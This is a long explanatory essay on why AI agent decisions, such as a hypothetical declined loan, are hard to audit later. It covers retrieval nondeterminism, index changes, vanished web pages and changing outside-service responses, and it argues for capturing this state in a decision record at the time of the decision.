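# The transient-state problem in auditing AI decisions

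## What an AI decision depends on, and what it means to reconstruct one

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, a system trained to continue text. The program lets the model search documents, call outside services and work in several steps before answering. The answer may be a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, shortlist a candidate or release a payment. If someone later disputes the decision, a regulator, a court or the company itself may audit it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

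An agent's decision is hard to reconstruct mainly because much of the material that shapes it exists only while the agent runs, such as a passage from a search, a reply from an outside service, or working text the model generated on the way to its answer. *Transient state* is material that influenced a decision while the system ran and that the system does not keep by default.

"Transient-state problem" is a plain description, not an established term, and work on the problem uses various others. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a "context governance gap" between giving an AI system access to information and ensuring that the information is approved, current and traceable. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses "decision reconstructability" for the ability to recover the path behind a decision, and the trade publisher TechTarget contrasts an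 ordinary audit trail with a "decision trail". *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses an older and broader term, "reviewability", which it applies to everything from the purchase of a system to the investigation of its results. These ideas overlap but are not the same. The context governance gap, for instance, is largely about whether a document should have been available to the agent at all.

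### How an agent reaches a decision

The agent program begins by assembling a text that contains the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model extends this text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software draws one. This step is called sampling, and its settings control how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Sampling is one reason the same prompt can lead to different completions, as *The Log is the Agent* (2026) notes.

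What the model generates need not be an answer. It may be a request to search a document collection or to call an outside service. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, and the loop continues until the model generates a final output or the program reaches a limit. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, writes such an execution as

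τ = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (t_L, a_L, r_L)],

where t is the name of a tool, a the arguments sent to it and r the result that came back. The number of calls, L, can itself differ from one run to the next.

Document search usually uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent text. Software computes an embedding for each passage and for the query, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A vector index then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, and the program adds their text to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The program adds tool responses to the input in the same way. A tool response is whatever an outside program returns, including errors and timeouts.

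Many models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each sentence of this reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes what comes next, including the answer, so the reasoning is an input to the decision as well as a product of the run.

The final output therefore depends on the instructions, the user's input, the retrieved passages, the tool responses, the intermediate reasoning, the model version and the sampling settings. Even the instructions may change from one use to the next. *The Evidence Locker Your Agent Doesn't Keep*, an engineering essay on tianpan.co, describes system prompts that a program assembles at the moment of use from settings that operators switch on and off, so the stored template does not show what the model received.

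### A declined loan

In a hypothetical case, a lender's agent declines a consumer loan on day 0. The message to the applicant gives their debt-to-income ratio as the reason. The applicant appeals in month 18.

| Material | Day 0 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Lending policy | Version 7, debt limit 40% of income | Version 9 |
| Credit-bureau score | 612 | 655 |
| Web page about the applicant's employer | Online; the agent fetched it | Gone |
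| Intermediate reasoning | About 2,000 tokens | Not kept |
| Model | In service | Retired |

The lender still has the application and the message. Practitioners consider this situation realistic. tianpan.co's *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later* also opens with a disputed loan denial, and notes that the model, prompt, document index and sampling settings each change or disappear on a separate schedule, unrelated to the date of an appeal.

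### Reconstruction, replay and rerun

People who ask to "reproduce" the decline could mean any of three operations.

*Reconstruction* means using records to establish what the system received and produced, without running anything. For example, an appeals officer reads the stored policy passage, bureau response and output.

*Replay* means running the agent program again with recorded model and service responses in place of live ones. The program receives the recorded score of 612 when it reaches its call to the credit bureau, and the recorded text when it reaches its call to the model. *The Log is the Agent* describes a strict form, in which the software compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference.

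*Rerun* means calling the live model or live services again with the old inputs. In month 18, the bureau returns 655, the page is missing, and a successor model generates the reasoning. The result may be another decline, but it would be a second decision about the same person. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on a recorder for agent runs, describes running an agent again as "a new experiment, not a reproduction."

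The literature does not consistently distinguish replay, rerun and reconstruction. Khatchadourian uses "replay" for any repeated execution under a stated configuration, then separates live reruns from controlled replays with frozen responses. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) lists three modes of replay. Its "narrate" mode is a read-only walk through the record, which is reconstruction, and its "live" mode is a rerun. Its "mock" mode feeds recorded tool outputs to a live model, often a newer one. This can show whether the newer model would reach the same verdict on the same facts, but it is still a rerun of the model and cannot recover what the old model generated.

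An explanation differs from all three operations because it gives an account of how or why the material led to the outcome. It may describe the model's internal computation or offer reasons in ordinary language. The lender could reconstruct the decline perfectly and still be unable to explain why the model gave the employer's web page any weight. It could also produce a fluent explanation in month 18 from the application and the message alone, without reconstructing anything. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws on Jennifer Cobbe's work on English law to further distinguish an explanation of how a decision was made from the reasons why it was made, and repeats Cobbe's warning that public bodies may offer justifications after the event.

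### Why a transcript is not a decision record

The application and the message are a transcript, and several quite different histories could lead from that application to that message. The agent may have applied version 7 correctly. It may have retrieved an older policy with a stricter limit, received a wrong figure for the applicant's debts, or found the debts acceptable and declined because of something on the employer's web page.

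ISACA, the professional association of information-systems auditors, calls this the "transcript trap". In its example, an internal assistant accurately answers a question about executive pay using data that the person asking had no right to see. The prompt and answer are on file, but they don't show what the assistant retrieved, whether this user was allowed to have it, or whether any access check ran. Pang and colleagues give a similar example of two procurement runs that both end in "approve". In one, the agent uses a current supplier alert, a valid policy and a successful budget check, and an authorised manager receives the recommendation. In the other, the alert is stale, the budget check times out, and the approval results from an informal override.

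Longer logs do not necessarily help. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the returned data, Nian and colleagues would call the action covered but not recoverable. A common half-measure is to store the identifiers of the retrieved passages but leave the text in the search index. tianpan.co objects that these identifiers are only pointers, and that the text they point to moves when somebody rebuilds the index.

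A *decision record* is stored material that lets someone later examine one decision without consulting any system that may have changed. For the loan, it would contain the instructions as assembled, the application, the text of the policy passages, the bureau's response, the content of the web page, the reasoning, the model version and sampling settings, the time, and the message the applicant received. tianpan.co lists much the same items but omits the reasoning. Brandes uses "decision record" more narrowly, for the record of the step that turned a contested claim into an official status. Brandes also sets a stricter requirement, that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the status, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it.

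*Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for agents, tries to measure the difference by testing whether six questions an auditor might ask can be answered from the record alone. All six can be answered from the system's own decision artefact, compared with an average of two from an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests. The score is weak evidence, since the same people designed the artefact and chose the questions. The log's omissions are more informative than the score. The log records neither the alternatives the system passed over nor the information needed to re-derive its choice.

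### The argument for capture

The argument for *capture*, which means copying transient state into a decision record while the decision is being made, has four premises.

Premise 1: The decision depended on state present at execution.

Premise 2: Nobody copied that state.

Premise 3: Nobody can recompute that state from what remains.

Premise 4: Auditing this decision requires that state.

Conclusion: Therefore what is not captured at execution cannot be audited later.

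Premise 1 follows from how agents work. Premise 2 describes a particular company's practice and is the only one of the four that the company can change at will. Premise 3 is a technical claim that may be true of one item and false of another. For example, the lender may well have version 7 of its policy in an archive, but the archive cannot show that the agent's search returned version 7. Premise 4 is a claim about what audits are for.

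Khatchadourian's notation shows why the argument is valid when all four hold. A recorder keeps only R = C(τ), where C(τ) is whatever it captures of the execution τ. If two executions, τ and τ′, leave the same record, so that C(τ) = C(τ′), but the answer to the auditor's question is "yes" for one and "no" for the other, then no analysis of R can settle the question. Nian and colleagues prove a related proposition for rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". If a field that the rule needs is missing from every step that could be relevant, compliance is undecidable, regardless of how many other events the log contains.

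Pang and colleagues produced the effect experimentally by injecting tool timeouts that the recorded graph of a decision did not represent. A detector working from the graph alone classified all 40 as harmless. In a larger comparison, adding the conditions of the replay to the record recovered 60 of 90 unresolved cases, and adding verification results recovered the remaining 30. Because the researchers planted these faults, the figures demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs in real companies.

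However, the conclusion is too broad. The premises support it only for a particular question about a particular decision. An auditor can still check whether a lender that lost the web page sent the notice on time. Auditors can also recover some information from incomplete evidence. Nian and colleagues report a method that plants statistical signals in a model's choice of words, so that an auditor can later identify which of several agents wrote each part of a final text. It attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens correctly. With the agents' identifiers removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. But someone has to plant the signals while the model is generating text, so the method is itself a limited form of capture, and the signals contain no information about what the bureau returned.

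### Does an audit need this material?

Premise 4 is the one a lender's lawyer would probably attack. The lawyer could argue that nobody needs the state behind a single decision, because the lender could test its agent on thousands of applications, measure how often it misapplies the policy or treats similar people differently, and be judged on the results.

For some audits this is right, and premise 4 is false for them. Unequal treatment of two groups is a pattern across many applicants, so an auditor could not detect it from the record of one decline. But the applicant in month 18 wants to know whether her own decline rested on the right policy and the right facts, and she can't determine that from an error rate of one in a hundred.

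A system's average behaviour can be a poor guide to what it did in a single run. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded executions on invented financial tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 sorted data problems in one set-up, it reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one of those cases all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one also called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. On a task of triaging compliance alerts, Gemini Flash gave the same recorded decision in all three runs on 68% of 50 cases; on the rest, the outcome depended on which run was examined. The models are no longer current, and the software filled in a default when it could not read a decision, so these percentages should not be applied to present systems. The argument requires only that a test can establish how an agent usually behaves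 without establishing what it did on day 0.

Testing also becomes less reliable as the system changes. By month 18 the provider has retired the model, so any test would be of its successor, which is a different system. Even with the same model, cleaning up the document collection could hide the fault. Sulpovar and colleagues imagine a procurement agent that approves a vendor under a superseded risk threshold because the old and current policies are in the same index. If the company removes the old policy before the auditor arrives, new tests won't reveal the fault. Some questions about general behaviour also depend on records of individual runs, such as Vispute and Kadam's example of how often an agent changes its plan after the first step.

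Another objection is that, although the appeal is about one decision, requiring a replay holds machines to a higher standard than people, because nobody can replay a loan officer's decision. The philosophical article *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) makes the more general point that a report on a job application never describes the committee members' neurons, only reasons such as an unconvincing reference or a lack of experience.

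Institutions review human decisions from a record captured in a file, rather than by replaying the person's thinking. In English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, courts mostly examine whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant, left out everything irrelevant and relied on accurate facts, rather than whether the outcome was right. For an automated decision, a reviewer could check much of this from the input data and the outputs that people relied on, without understanding the model. US courts tie review more closely to the moment of decision. As Brandes summarises the rule, they judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and treat reasons supplied afterwards with suspicion.

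These rules bind public bodies, but a similar rule applies to lenders. Regulation B, as published by the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and any other written or recorded information used in evaluating it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the outcome. An appeal in month 18 falls within that period. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows the file to consist of photocopies or microfilm, so here too the reviewer works from a copy that somebody made. It is unclear whether the regulation's wording covers a web page that an agent fetched but never saved.

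The comparison with human decisions supports premise 4 more strongly for some records than for others. The case for keeping the policy passage, the score and the web page is strong, since a loan officer's file would be expected to contain their equivalents. The 2,000 tokens of reasoning are harder to justify keeping, because no file contains a loan officer's thoughts. But a loan officer can at least be questioned in month 18, even if her memory is poor, whereas anything a successor model generates about the old decline is new text and not testimony. Vispute and Kadam add that doctors and judges do write down their reasoning, and that reviewers find case notes and legal opinions useful even though they are self-reported. They concede that a model's stated reasons may be a rationalisation that does not match the process behind the answer. An appeals officer can check the decline against the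 40% limit from the stored policy, score and debts alone. She has little to go on in deciding whether the employer's web page counted against the applicant unless the reasoning was also kept, and she would still have reason to doubt that evidence.

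## Why a document search returns different passages later

The lender may still have version 7 of its policy in an archive, but the agent read only the few passages that a search returned on day 0. To select them, software split the documents into passages, embedded the passages, searched for those nearest to the query and kept the closest k, a number the operator chooses. Any of these four steps can give a different result in month 18, even if version 7 has not changed.

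### Splitting the documents

Search systems usually index short pieces of a document, known as chunks, and chunk size affects what a search can find. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) split 20,958 paragraphs into chunks of 80, 100, 120 or 140 tokens and discarded the very short ones. This processing lost the answers to 23 of 500 test questions with 80-token chunks, but only 3 with 140-token chunks. Each chunk size produced a different set of passages, so each needed its own index.

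Suppose version 7 sets the debt limit at 40% of income, and the next sentence makes an exception for applicants with a guarantor. If a chunk ended between the two sentences, the agent may have read the limit without the exception. The archived policy contains both sentences, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether the agent read the exception. A new search can't show this either if the lender has since changed its chunk size.

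Routine updates also remove old chunks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises operators to delete all of a document's chunks whenever the document changes, then split, embed and insert the new text. This prevents an agent from retrieving outdated text, but it also deletes the passages used in earlier decisions. The guide recommends labeling each chunk with a version number and an indexing time, so that someone can later check which version the model saw. That works only if the lender also copies the label somewhere it will remain after the chunk is deleted. Upload dates alone don't show which version the agent retrieved, because a distributed database may take a while to make new text searchable. An agent could still retrieve version 7 shortly after the lender uploaded version 8.

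### Embedding the passages and the query

The passages and the query need embeddings from the same model, since embeddings from different models are not comparable. A lender that adopts a new embedding model must therefore embed its whole collection again, and its search results may change a great deal.

In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) measured how much search results change with the embedding model, using ReproRAG, their software for testing whether document searches are repeatable. They ran 100 queries over 5,000 documents with three models and compared the top 50 results. The search was exact, so only the models could cause differences. BGE and E5 had 54% of their results in common, while Qwen shared 45% with BGE and 43% with E5. The models also ranked the shared documents quite differently. The Qwen model appears to be a general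 language model rather than one trained for search, which may have lowered its two figures. The three models also came from different developers, so upgrading from one version of a model to the next might change the results less.

Numerical precision has a much smaller effect. Software can store each number in an embedding with 32 bits or, to save memory, with 16. In the ReproRAG tests, switching from the standard 32-bit format to the standard 16-bit one moved the BGE embeddings by a distance of about 0.0006, and the largest shift between any two formats was about 0.006. The tests did not measure whether the search results changed. Such a small shift can only swap passages that are almost equally close to the query, as two versions of the same policy paragraph would probably be.

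At a fixed precision, each of the three models produced identical embeddings in five separate runs. The lender could therefore recompute the old query's embedding if it kept the embedding model. If it used a commercial embedding service that has since withdrawn the model, it could not do this, even with every passage's embedding on file. Saving the query's embedding on day 0 would avoid the problem.

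### Finding the nearest passages

The simplest search compares the query with every passage. Search time grows in proportion to the size of the collection, so large systems usually use an approximate search, which is faster but may miss some of the nearest passages. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced a popular method called HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World).

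HNSW turns the collection into a graph, in which each passage has links to some of its near neighbours. The graph has several layers. The bottom layer contains every passage, and each layer above it contains fewer passages with longer links between them. When the software inserts a passage, it draws the passage's highest layer at random:

l = ⌊−ln(u) · m_L⌋,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, m_L controls how quickly the layers thin out, and the brackets mean rounding down. Most passages get l = 0 and appear only in the bottom layer.

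A search starts from a fixed entry point in the top layer. It moves to a linked passage that is closer to the query, continues until no link leads any closer, then drops to the next layer and repeats. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest passages found so far, with a maximum length set by efSearch. The search repeatedly examines the neighbours of the unexplored passage nearest the query, and stops when that passage is farther from the query than the farthest one on a full list. It then returns the closest k passages from the list. If no link that it followed leads to a relevant passage, the search misses that passage. A longer list makes this less likely but takes more time.

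The links depend on the random draws and on the insertion order, since a new passage can only connect to passages already inserted. Malkov and Yashunin expected the order to affect performance slightly, but later measurements found larger effects. In *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*, Elliott and Clark (2024) changed only the order and shifted recall, the share of the true top 10 that the search finds, by up to 12.8 percentage points. With real product images inserted category by category, the shift was up to 8 points. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), shuffling the insertion order of one text collection improved accuracy by 3.7 points at an efSearch of 25, but by only 0.8 points at 520.

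These averages probably understate the problem for an audit. Two graphs with the same recall can still miss different passages, and an appeals officer cares about which passages one query returned.

### Can the same search be repeated?

To test repeatability, Sulpovar and colleagues generated 1,060 documents from ten templates, wrote 50 queries, and ran each query 20 times with three search methods. The first was embedding search with HNSW, which returned the top three documents. The second was BM25, a standard keyword search that scores documents by the words they share with the query. The third was their own ContextNest system, which selects approved documents by tags such as "runbook" or "payments-service".

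Keyword search and tag selection returned the same documents every time, while embedding search varied on 40 of the 50 queries. Its average overlap between runs was 0.611 on the Jaccard measure, which is the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

This measure gives partly matching lists a lower score than a simple percentage would. If two lists of three documents have two in common, they share 67% of their documents, but their Jaccard overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

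However, the design of the test made variation very likely. The researchers rebuilt the HNSW index every five runs with the documents in a new random order, and switched between the resulting indices. They also set efSearch to 4, which gives the search little chance of recovering from a bad route. In Elliott and Clark's 2024 survey of default settings, the lowest fixed value was 10. FAISS, the library used in this test, had a default of 16, while pgvector's was 40 and Weaviate's was 100. A few systems set efSearch equal to k, which would be 3 here, so a value as low as 4 has some precedent. But with only 1,060 documents, an exact search would have taken little compute and would not have relied on a graph. The first author also has a financial interest in the company that owns ContextNest.

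Rebuilding the index may have caused all the variation in the worst result, a query with an average overlap of only 0.210. Twenty runs make 190 pairs, and if four indices served five runs each, 40 of those pairs used the same index. If runs on the same index always returned the same passages and runs on different indices shared none, the average overlap would be 40/190, or about 0.21. The paper does not make this calculation or report results for each index, so the match could be a coincidence.

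The ReproRAG tests support the same conclusion. The researchers built each index five times from the same stored embeddings, with the same random seed (the starting value for the software's random draws). Every index type they tried, including HNSW, returned identical results in all five runs. Results also stayed identical when they searched on graphics processors or split the collection across four machines. So rebuilding an index doesn't change the results if the builder uses the same embeddings, order and random draws, whereas Sulpovar and colleagues got different results when they changed the order.

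A lender would struggle to meet those conditions after 18 months of additions and deletions. Its database may also use several graphs, because operators often keep multiple copies of an index, called replicas, to share the load. The search company Lucidworks warns that one type of replica in Solr, an open-source search engine, builds its own HNSW graph, so results can differ between copies with the same documents. *Search results consistency with vector search* (2025), a Solr user's mailing-list post, describes a query that found anywhere from 8 to 111 documents depending on which replica handled it. In a milder case, a Weaviate user reports in *Non deterministic vector search return* that two identical queries differed in about 10 to 15 of 1,000 results.

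Even a single unchanged copy can give varying results. In a forum post, *Recurring searches with the same request for dense_vector exhibit consistency issues*, a user describes loading 10,000 random vectors into Elasticsearch, another search engine, and repeating each of 100 queries 100 times. Version 8.7.0 was consistent, but three versions from 8.13.4 onwards were not. The likely cause is a change that Elastic describes in *Speeding up multi-graph vector search*. Elasticsearch divides an index into segments, each with its own graph, and can search them in parallel. Since version 8.13, these parallel searches have exchanged their best results so far, which lets some of them stop early. The outcome may depend on which search runs faster. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the user's observation that merging everything into one segment made the results stable. Random vectors are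 an unusually hard case for HNSW, so the test doesn't show how often real document searches vary.

HNSW results don't have to vary. When the developers of Lucene, the library underneath both engines, noticed different results from an identical index, they logged the problem as *Non-deterministic results from KnnVectorQuery?* and resolved it in version 9.1. But the lender would need to know how its own database behaved on day 0.

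### How new documents push out old results

The last step keeps only the closest k passages, so new documents can change the results even if the rest of the system works perfectly. Another ReproRAG experiment indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries and saved the top 50 results for each. It then added about 1,980 documents without rebuilding the index and ran the queries again. On average, about 80% of the old top 50 remained. This average was almost the same for HNSW and two other index types, although with HNSW the share ranged from 64% to 92% depending on the query. The documents that remained always kept their relative order.

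The paper does not explain the 80%, but simple arithmetic does. Suppose the new documents are, on average, as good a match for each query as the old ones, and that the search is exact. With N old documents and A new ones, each place in the new top 50 goes to an old document with probability N/(N + A). Any old document that still makes the list must have been on it before, because additions can only push documents down. The expected share that remains is therefore

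N / (N + A) = 7,920 / 9,900 = 0.80.

So growth alone predicts the observed loss. By the same reasoning, if a collection doubled in size, a search would still return about half of its old results. The loss is more serious for an agent that reads only three passages and needs all of them. The chance that all three remain is about 0.8³, or 51%, in the ReproRAG case, and about 13% after the collection doubles.

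The old documents keep their order because the search sorts by distance from the query, and adding a document does not change those distances. In keyword search, new documents can reorder the old results as well as displace them, because BM25 gives rare words more weight and new documents change how rare a word is. Keyword search had a perfect score in the ContextNest test, but the collection in that test never changed.

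A company's new documents are not a random sample, because a revised policy closely resembles the one it replaces and tends to match the same queries. If the lender left version 7 in its index and added versions 8 and 9, three near-copies of the paragraph on debt limits would compete for the same few places in the search results. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives a similar example from software documentation, in which a question about one version of Node.js, a programming tool, retrieves passages from three versions that describe the same function differently, as experimental, stable or due for removal.

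Sulpovar and colleagues also tested whether such mixtures lead to wrong answers. They took six documents and added an outdated version of each that contradicted the current one on five facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 30 questions about those facts using text from three kinds of search, and another model graded the answers. With tag selection, which could only return current documents, 97% of the answers passed. With keyword search, 93% passed when the collection included the outdated documents and 90% when it didn't.

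The paper presents this as a win for tag selection, but these percentages correspond to 29, 28 and 27 questions out of 30. Removing the outdated documents made keyword search worse by one question, so we can learn very little from the totals about the harm that old versions cause. In one more informative failure, the model was asked which error format the company's software should use and confidently described the one in the archived standard, because the search had returned that version instead of the current one. In the loan case, the equivalent mistake would be declining an application under the wrong debt limit.

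### Is an equivalent passage good enough?

Losing a particular passage might not matter much if the same information is still available elsewhere. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that it often is. The paper compares the contents of ten software repositories in October 2024 and October 2025, using 203 programming questions whose answers depended on 640 key facts. Over that year, LangChain, the largest source of relevant documents, shrank by 67%, yet the 2025 collection still supported all but one of the facts.

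The supporting text had often moved to other repositories. LangChain supplied 51% of the relevant documents in 2024 but 25% in 2025, while the share from its competitor LlamaIndex rose from 16% to 23%. For one question about an error in loading files, almost all the relevant documents came from LangChain in 2024, but a year later they were spread over six repositories.

The result calls for some caution because a language model judged whether each document supported a fact, and the researchers used the known answers and key facts as search queries. The result therefore shows that the facts were still somewhere in the collection, not that an agent with only the original question would have found them. Kuissi and colleagues also point out that in other fields the facts themselves may change.

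Even so, the finding is reassuring for a programmer, who only needs a correct answer, whichever repository it comes from. But an appeals officer needs to know what the agent read, and an equivalent passage can mislead her about that.

Suppose version 9 of the policy has the same 40% limit as version 7. A search in month 18 finds that limit in version 9, and the decline looks correct. But on day 0 the agent may have retrieved version 6, which had a stricter limit, and declined an applicant who qualified. If version 9 had instead raised the limit to 45%, the search would make the decline of an applicant at 42% look like a mistake, although it was correct under version 7.

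The archive shows which limit was in force on day 0, so the officer can check whether the decline was correct under that limit. If the decline was wrong, however, she can't tell from the archive whether the search returned the wrong policy or the model misapplied the right one. The lender would need to know this to find other applicants affected by the same error.

### Freezing the search system

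The lender could try to preserve the whole search system so that it can repeat the old search. *LiveVectorLake* (2026) describes a database that keeps earlier versions of the collection, so that users can search it as it stood at a given time. Some existing products have similar features. Qdrant and Elasticsearch can save a snapshot of an index and restore it later, and LanceDB keeps earlier versions of its tables. The paper's claim that current RAG systems cannot search past versions is therefore true of a basic set-up but too strong in general. Sulpovar and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may add snapshots or versioned indices to an ordinary search system.

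A snapshot shows the index only at the moment it was taken. If the lender takes one every night, uploads a new policy at 11 a.m. and declines the loan at noon, the previous night's snapshot lacks the new policy. The next one contains it, but may also contain changes from the afternoon. To reconstruct the index as it was at noon, the lender would have to log every change between snapshots, or keep old versions of each passage with the times they became searchable.

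Keeping the documents is also not enough to repeat the search. The lender would need several other things:

| What the lender must keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The query as the agent wrote it | The model may have composed the query itself, so it need not appear in the loan application |
| The chunks, or the exact rules for making them | Otherwise the passages may begin and end in different places |
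| The embedding model and its precision, or the query's embedding | Otherwise the lender cannot compare the old query with the old passages |
| The graph, or the insertion order and random seed | A different graph can lead to different passages |
| The software version, efSearch and k | These determine how far the search goes and how much it returns |
| Any filters or access rights | These determine which documents the agent could retrieve |

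A snapshot of the index may include the chunks and the graph, but it usually doesn't include the query or the agent's access rights. If the results depended on which replica handled the query or on the timing of parallel searches, an auditor with all four could still only tell what the agent probably retrieved.

An auditor needs less information to reproduce a selection based on tags. In ContextNest, the result depends only on the tags requested, the state of the collection at a numbered checkpoint, and the stored version history. An auditor who has all three can work out which documents the system selected, without an embedding model or a graph. But people must tag the documents correctly, and someone must choose the right tags for each query. In the ContextNest determinism test, the researchers wrote each selection to match exactly one document. An agent that chose its own tags might choose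 differently from one run to the next, so the lender would have to record the tags it chose.

For most appeals, copying the retrieved passages into the decision record on day 0 is simpler. The copies take up little space, since the agent reads only a few passages, and they stay the same even if the search would return something else later. But they don't include what the search missed. If the applicant says the agent overlooked the exception for guarantors, the officer can confirm this by comparing the copies with version 7 in the archive. She would need the old index only to find out why the search missed it.

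## Why answers from outside services cannot be fetched again

The lender could have saved its own index, but it can't snapshot the other organisations' systems that supplied the credit score of 612 and the web page about the applicant's employer. If nobody copied those two responses on day 0, an appeals officer in month 18 can only repeat the requests or look for the same information elsewhere.

A service's response depends on more than the request:

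r = d(f(s, q, c)).

Here q is the request, c is what the service can detect about the caller, s is the data the service holds at that moment, and f is the software that turns these into an answer. The last step, d, is delivery, which may cut the answer short or replace it with an error. The officer can be sure of getting the same response only if all five are the same as on day 0, and she controls at most the request and some facts about the caller.

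### The data has moved on

The bureau returns 655 in month 18 because the applicant's credit file has changed. Share prices and exchange rates can change within seconds, while web pages usually last longer. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of the pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023. At a constant rate, about 5% of pages would disappear each year, or 7% in 18 months. The real rate probably depends on the age and type of page, but this rough estimate suggests that most pages an agent reads will still be online when an applicant appeals.

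A page that still loads may not have the same content as when the agent read it. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) describes an earlier study of web references in theses, which found that 23% of the links were dead and that the content had drifted in about 50% of cases. A changed page can mislead an auditor more than a missing one. An officer who gets an error when she opens an employer's page knows that she lacks evidence. If the employer has rewritten the page, she may assume that the agent read the new text.

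Search results change much faster. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared results from the same queries run two months apart. The two sets of ordinary Google results had 45% of their pages in common. For AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its results, the overlap was 18%.

The researchers also asked AI search services questions that call for "yes", "no" or "neither". When they repeated the questions, up to 27% of the answers had changed after five minutes, and up to 28% after a day. Because the maximum barely rose with the longer wait, most of these changes probably came from randomness in the services rather than from new information on the web.

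*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) gives a better idea of how much difference time makes. It covers 90 days of citations by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, which cite some pages of a website more often than others. The paper measures how much of that variation between pages carries over from one period to another. Within a two-week window, 63% to 67% of it was repeatable.

| Service | Still shared two weeks later | Still shared ten weeks later |
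|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

According to the paper, the services write new search queries for every answer, and the results change over the weeks. An agent that looked up the applicant's employer again in month 18 would therefore probably read different pages, even if everything it read on day 0 were still online.

### The answer depended on who asked

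An officer who searches for the employer in her own browser sends a different request from the agent's. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compares the sources that search engines return on different types of device and in different locations. For ordinary Google results and AI Overviews, changing the location lowered the similarity scores by only 0.01 to 0.02, and changing the device had a larger effect. Kirsten and colleagues also found only minor differences between searches from the United States and Germany. Location may matter more for some queries, such as a search for a small local employer.

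In the same comparison of search engines, cosmetic edits to a query that left its meaning unchanged also led to different sources. For AI Overviews, the similarity of the sources before and after an edit correlated at 0.62 with the similarity of the text. So the officer needs the agent's exact query, not a summary of what it was looking for.

The caller's identity matters most for services that are not open to the public. A manager may see records in a company's personnel database that other staff cannot. A credit bureau may offer several scoring formulas, so an officer whose department subscribes to a different one could get a different score from an unchanged credit file.

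### Calls that change something

Repeating a call can also do harm. If an agent paid a supplier, sending the same instruction again might pay the supplier twice. If it booked the last seat on a flight, a second attempt would fail because the flight was full, and the officer might wrongly conclude that the agent had invented the booking.

Requesting information can change the record being consulted. In the United States, a lender's check on a loan applicant usually adds a "hard inquiry" to the applicant's credit file, which other lenders can see and may lower the score slightly. Repeating the check could therefore harm the person whose complaint the officer is investigating. The check on day 0 may have affected the next score, so even a second request that afternoon might not have returned 612.

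Some payment services offer a partial solution. They let the caller attach a unique key to each request, and return the original response if the same key arrives again. The keys are meant to prevent accidental duplicates, so a service has little reason to keep them for 18 months. Many services also offer a test mode in which no money moves, but its responses are simulated and can't show what the real service returned.

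### Withdrawn services and redesigned websites

By month 18, the service may no longer exist. Grounding with Bing Search, for example, supplies AI models with information from the web. Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) allow the company to withdraw the service immediately by written notice. Microsoft can also change it at any time, and warns that some changes "may cause your Application to stop working."

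Agents that use websites as a person would, by clicking and typing, have a related problem. A redesign can stop them from reaching information that is still there. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) aims to measure this effect. It explains that the live web is unsuitable for such tests because websites change unpredictably, so researchers can't control what differs between two tests. If an agent does worse in June than in January, the cause could be the agent, the page layout, the content or an advertisement. Ordinary simulated websites have the opposite limitation, because they never change.

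They solved this by building an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. They modelled the designs on different periods of the web, using old pages from the Internet Archive, and kept the tasks and data fixed. Any difference in success between versions should therefore come from the interface. They wrote 231 goals, which makes 1,386 tasks across the six versions, and averaged the results over three runs.

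The effect depended on how the agent viewed the page. One small model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, completed 20.4% to 27.8% of tasks when it read the page's code, and 2.6% to 21.4% when it worked from screenshots with labels on the buttons and links. Training on one design didn't prepare a model for others. A version of Qwen-3 4B trained on the oldest design completed 23.0% of tasks on that design and 9.7% on a modern one, where pop-up advertisements could also interrupt the agent. People completed about 97% of tasks on every version.

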